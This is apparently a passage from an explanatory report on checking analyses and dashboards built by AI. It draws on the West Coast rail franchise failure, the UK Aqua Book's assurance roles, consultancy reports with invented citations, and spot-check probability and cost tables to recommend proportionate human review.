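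A committee then used its own judgement to change the loans. It asked First Group for £190 million and Virgin for £40 million, although the calculations showed that Virgin needed no loan. The minister who approved the award did not know this. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) found that officials had written to her that the loan kept the chance of default at 4.4%, as the published method required, but the committee had not followed that method.

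By December 2012 the department had spent an estimated £8.9 million on staff and advisers for the competition, the court case and the reviews. The chair of Parliament's spending watchdog later put the cost at £50 million "at the very least", according to UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*.

### Four roles and a rule about effort

In October 2012 the UK government commissioned a review of all the models behind its policies, led by Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official. He reported in March 2013. In 2015 the Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guidance on producing and checking analysis. The revised edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles. The last column of the table below applies these roles to an AI-built dashboard.

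| Role | Job | For an AI-built dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Sets out the question and agrees that the planned analysis will answer it | The manager who asks |
| Analyst | Designs and carries out the analysis, and tests it | The AI analyst |
| Assurer | Reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors | Often nobody |
| Approver | Examines the work of the analyst and the assurer, and confirms that the checking was adequate | Often the same manager |

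On a quick job, one person may hold several of these roles, but the analyst and the assurer must always be separate. An AI analyst that reviews its own work doesn't meet this standard. A manager who checks the AI's answer meets it, at least formally, but someone hoping for a particular answer makes a poor assurer. A second model from another company also gives some separation, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

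The book also distinguishes verification, which checks whether an analysis does what its specification requires, from validation, which checks whether it suits its purpose. A model that is sound for testing a policy on economic growth can pass verification but fail validation when officials use it to decide the size of a loan.

Every analysis needs some checking, but the effort should be proportionate to the risk, which depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Analysts can rarely reduce the harm, so extra checks have to make errors less likely. If the risk is still high, the Government Analysis Function advises stopping the work, transferring the risk, or making sure the commissioner fully understands it. New methods need more checking, as do decisions that rest on a single analysis. Old work reused for a new purpose may need checking again, a step the department skipped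 in 2012.

The 2025 edition adds guidance on "black box" models, including AI, whose workings are hard to see or explain. For these models, the book puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having subject experts test the outputs. It also recommends automatic tests for unexpected behaviour and regular reviews, because a model can become less accurate as the world changes. Much of this advice suits models that make predictions. An AI analyst is easier to check in one respect, because anyone who knows SQL can read the query it wrote, even though nobody can see why it wrote it.

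It is hard to tell how many errors the Aqua Book has prevented. Its editors credit it with changing the culture of government analysis, which does not show that errors fell. They also describe a recent failure at the Department for Education, which developed a tool for rating the quality of an organisation's checks. The department's own checks still missed an error it made in the school funding figures for 2024–25. It then commissioned and published an independent review.

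### Reports that someone should have checked

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents in customer service. It withdrew the report the following June after organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The errors were in the sources rather than the calculations, so the case is not evidence of how well AI adds up figures.

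GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 of the report's citations. Five were accurate, 28 loosely matched real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace. A more serious problem was that, of the 33 traceable sources, only 12 fully supported the claim they were cited for, while seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. For example, the report cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway was using AI agents, but the press release never mentions AI. In another source, the "agents" were human staff.

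GPTZero sells citation-checking software, so it benefits from finding bad citations. But The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that the Financial Times verified the errors and that all the organisations named disputed the claims about them. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the citations and that nobody at KPMG checked them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

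One of GPTZero's smaller points is a mismatch it considers suspicious. The report stated that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top" investment priority, but in KPMG's own survey, published the same month, 71% called it "a top" priority. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, because far more people will call something a top priority than the top priority. Either way, a reader who compared the two figures would have had good reason to ask about the difference, but trade publications repeated the 55% instead.

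In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* also described invented citations in several of the firm's reports. Careful review can miss such citations. Fortune (2026) reported that GPTZero had found them in at least 53 of more than 4,000 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. At least three reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers mostly judge a paper's ideas, and few have time to look up every reference.

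*84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports an August survey in which 84% of executives trusted the accuracy of AI and 26% said that internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 10% of them trusted AI and knew of such an error. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the errors were in financial reporting.

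The 26% is a share of executives, not of reports, so it isn't an error rate. It also leaves out errors that no audit found, so a company that never checks would have none to report. Such surveys often come from firms that sell advice or software for the problem they measure, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

### How much a spot check can find

Few organisations can check every figure. The alternative is to check some at random, and a short calculation shows how much that can achieve.

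If a share p of the figures are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen figure is right is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)^n, as long as the errors are independent of each other. So the chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 5% of figures wrong, 14 checks give 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. It takes 59 checks to reach 95%.

| Share of figures that are wrong | Checks for at least a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for at least a 95% chance |
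|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 20% | 4 | 14 |

Spot checks are good at exposing bad work, but a small check that finds no errors is weak evidence that the work is good. Anyone who checked five of KPMG's 45 citations at random would have had an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 14 that did not support their claims, even if all the untraceable ones were sound. But if 19% of a report's figures were wrong, a random check of 14 figures would still find no errors about 5% of the time.

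The chance of finding an error on a small dashboard is higher than the formula gives, because nobody checks the same figure twice. If one of 20 figures is wrong, checking 14 of them finds it 70% of the time. The chance is lower if the checker misses some errors. In the web-search study, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers they examined. If 5% of figures are wrong, a checker who notices only half of the errors has a 30% chance of finding one in 14 checks, compared with 51% for a checker who notices them all.

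### One definition behind many figures

The formula assumes that each figure is right or wrong independently of the others, which is rarely true of a dashboard. At the fictional retailer, net sales are used to calculate the growth rate, the average order value, the sales per shop and each region's share. If net sales are calculated without subtracting returns, all of these figures can be wrong together.

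This changes which figures to check. Take a dashboard with 100 figures built on 20 definitions, each feeding five figures, and suppose that one definition is wrong. Five figures are then wrong, or 5%. If the checker compares 14 figures with the original records, the chance of finding the fault depends on how they choose them:

| How the checker picks 14 figures | Chance of finding the wrong definition |
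|---|---|
| The first 14 on the screen, which share three definitions | 15% |
| At random | 54% |
| One from each of 14 definitions | 70% |

It makes sense to list the 20 definitions first and check one figure from each, because that would be certain to find the fault.

These checks fail if they use the same faulty definition as the report, because every recalculated figure will then match. This could have happened with the railway loan. The department had given bidders a simplified table for estimating their loans, but officials had derived it from the model, so it was also in 2010 prices and would have agreed with the model. The figures have to be compared with something that doesn't share the fault, such as the company's accounts or the original order.

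### Ten minutes, an hour or a day

A manager can decide how long to spend checking a figure by asking what would happen if it were wrong. Ten minutes is enough if the figure will only prompt a conversation. An hour is appropriate for a decision that costs real money but is easy to reverse, such as repeating a promotion. A day is appropriate if the decision is hard to undo, or if the figure will go to the board, a regulator or the public. Each row below adds to the ones above it.

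| Time | Step | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Read the definition of the figure that matters most, including its period and units | A measure that doesn't fit the decision |
| Ten minutes | Compare the figure with a total from outside the dashboard | Double counting, missing days or regions |
| Ten minutes | Change the date range and one filter | Typed-in numbers, broken filters |
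| Ten minutes | Compare the bars with their labels, and see where the axis starts | Distorted charts |
| Ten minutes | Open two of the sources cited for outside facts | Invented or misread sources |
| An hour | Have a colleague check one figure per definition against the original records | Wrong definitions, joins and filters |
| An hour | Trace three records whose correct treatment the manager already knows | Errors at the edge of a rule |
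| An hour | Read the prompt in the system's log, and count the runs | A request that hinted at the answer, or a favourable run picked from several |
| An hour | Ask for the result with a second measure and a second comparison | A choice that decided the answer |
| A day | Have an analyst calculate the main figure from its written definition, without seeing the AI's result | Mistakes that every AI run shares |
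| A day | Rerun a neutral request on two companies' models | A result that few analyses would give |
| A day | Have a specialist read the formula of any statistical model | Unsuitable controls, false certainty |
| A day | Write down what was and wasn't checked, and when the analysis expires | Later use for the wrong purpose |

The ten-minute check covers one figure, or perhaps two, and will almost never find an error elsewhere on the dashboard, so the manager should start by naming the decision and the number it depends on. In 2012, an official would have needed only a minute to ask "Is this in today's prices?" Comparing the number with an outside total, the same reconciliation that catches many faulty queries, needs no technical knowledge if the finance team publishes a monthly figure.

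In a one-hour review, a colleague who did not write the request can spend about 40 minutes checking figures, which is enough for ten at the web-search study's pace of roughly four minutes each. If each figure had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, ten checks would find at least one error 40% of the time. If the chance were 20%, they would do so 89% of the time. An hour is therefore usually enough to reject a bad dashboard, and one error is a reason to look for its cause before checking anything else.

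An analyst can spend a day recalculating one figure instead of the whole dashboard. They should do this without seeing the AI's result, because people are tempted to stop looking for mistakes once the two numbers match. If the numbers differ, the cause is often a choice nobody wrote down, such as whether to count orders that customers cancelled the next day. The manager then has to make that choice, and the figure's definition needs updating.

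A dashboard that refreshes every morning doesn't need a full check every morning. When an analysis repeats, the Government Analysis Function advises concentrating on version control and on the data and settings for each run. For a dashboard, that means automatic tests of totals and row counts at each refresh, and a new human check when somebody changes a definition, a table or the AI model. The organisation should also repeat the check, as thoroughly as the new decision requires, whenever someone wants to use an old figure for another purpose.

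The Aqua Book allows urgent work to skip some steps, provided the person who asked for it knows which risks remain. A note beside a figure, such as "We have not checked returns after 15 October", takes a few seconds to write.

### What the checking costs

Suppose that each person's time costs $60 an hour. Ten minutes of a manager's time then costs $10, an hour with a colleague costs $120, and eight hours of an analyst's time costs $480. Suppose also that 5% of dashboards contain an error that would change the decision, and that each level of checking catches another fifth of those errors. Each level then reduces the chance of a bad decision by one percentage point (5% × 20%), so it pays for itself only if a bad decision would cost at least 100 times as much as the check:

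| Extra check | Cost | Worth doing if a wrong decision would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $10 | $1,000 |
| An hour | $120 | $12,000 |
| A day | $480 | $48,000 |

The 5% and the 20% are guesses, and a company should replace them with its own figures. If errors were twice as common, the thresholds would halve. Even with these rough numbers, a ten-minute check is worthwhile for most decisions that matter at all, while a day-long check is too much for most dashboards.

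The time needed for checking also depends on how many dashboards there are. Ten-minute checks on 20 new dashboards a week would take a manager more than three hours, which could use up much of the time AI had saved. Dhanoa and colleagues list dashboard proliferation, dashboard "rot" and accountability for AI-made content among the issues that need more work. The easiest way to reduce the checking is to delete dashboards that nobody uses. Giving the others expiry dates would also help, because each would lapse unless somebody asked to keep it.

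### When sign-off becomes a formality

A serious objection is that people will mark the checks as done without looking. The railway competition supports this objection, since the department had plenty of review. Internal auditors rated two relevant reports "substantial", meaning that systems were working well with only minor weaknesses, although one of them found that projects were choosing their own routes to approval. The National Audit Office concluded that managers "took too much comfort" from such exercises.

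The last review was of a consultant's report that Virgin sent the department five days before the announcement. In it, the consultant argued, among other things, that the extra capital required was very unlikely to be enough. A senior official carried out what the department called a "high level review" and found no new, significant issues. The minister approved the award on 14 August. The inquiry for the Department for Transport found that the pressure to finish on time had overridden concern for quality.

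A signature is also a weak check if the person signing doesn't hear about problems. A few days after the committee set the loans in June, the department's outside lawyers raised concerns about how it had done so, but nobody told the minister or the department's most senior official. An assurer therefore needs to be able to contact the approver directly, and the approver should see at least one piece of original evidence, such as the table behind the main figure, as well as the summary.

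Records make careless checking easier to spot. A useful log gives the figure, the outside source, both values and the checker's name, not just a tick. Logs matter for one-off analyses as well as regular ones because, according to Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one-off results often feed into important policy decisions. If a team logs 59 checks on figures from separate definitions and never finds an error, then probably either fewer than 5% of its figures are wrong or its checkers aren't looking properly.

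An organisation can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Britain's energy department trains staff from across government on a deliberately sabotaged model. A company could do the same with a copy of a dashboard by doubling one total, dropping a region and swapping a definition, then asking the usual reviewers to check it. If they find six of ten planted errors, their catch rate is about 60%, although ten is a small sample and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The test needs repeating periodically, and the reviewers shouldn't know which dashboards contain planted errors.

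Reviewing a sample of dashboards is another safeguard. Britain's tax authority has a small team that independently reviews analyses from across the department, including some of its most important models. Even if such a team examined only one dashboard in 20, anyone who signed off a dashboard would know that a colleague might later check it again.
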